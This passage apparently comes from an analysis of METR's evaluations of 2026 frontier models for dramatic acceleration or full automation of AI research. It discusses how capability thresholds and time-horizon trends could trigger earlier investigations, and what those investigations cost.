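| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Fully automated AI research | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, September 2026 | Fully automated AI research | A few tests and information from Anthropic |

Full automation is much more demanding than a tenfold speed-up, so METR's later statements do not rule out the dramatic acceleration short of full automation that METR had warned of in May 2026. This does not show that METR deliberately relaxed its standards.

 

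METR asked about dramatic acceleration in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 and measured it in its assessment of Anthropic. But readers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether a model that METR cleared in June 2026 would also have passed the test it used in November 2025.

The two approaches can work together if crossing a threshold starts a closer investigation instead of settling the verdict. The threshold then has to be low enough to leave time for the investigation. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and horizons that double every 105 days grow by a factor of 1.7 in that time. A measured horizon may also be too low, since the upper confidence limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2.2 times the central estimate. To allow for both and finish before a model's true horizon reached 20 hours, METR would have had to start when it measured a horizon of about five and a half hours.

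GPT-5.2 passed that level in December 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* began about two months later, but the detailed assessment of acceleration at Anthropic did not start until August. A low trigger would sometimes lead to an investigation that found nothing. The Anthropic assessment occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, a small cost for METR, which raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It is harder to get companies to agree in advance to give evaluators access when a model reaches the trigger level.
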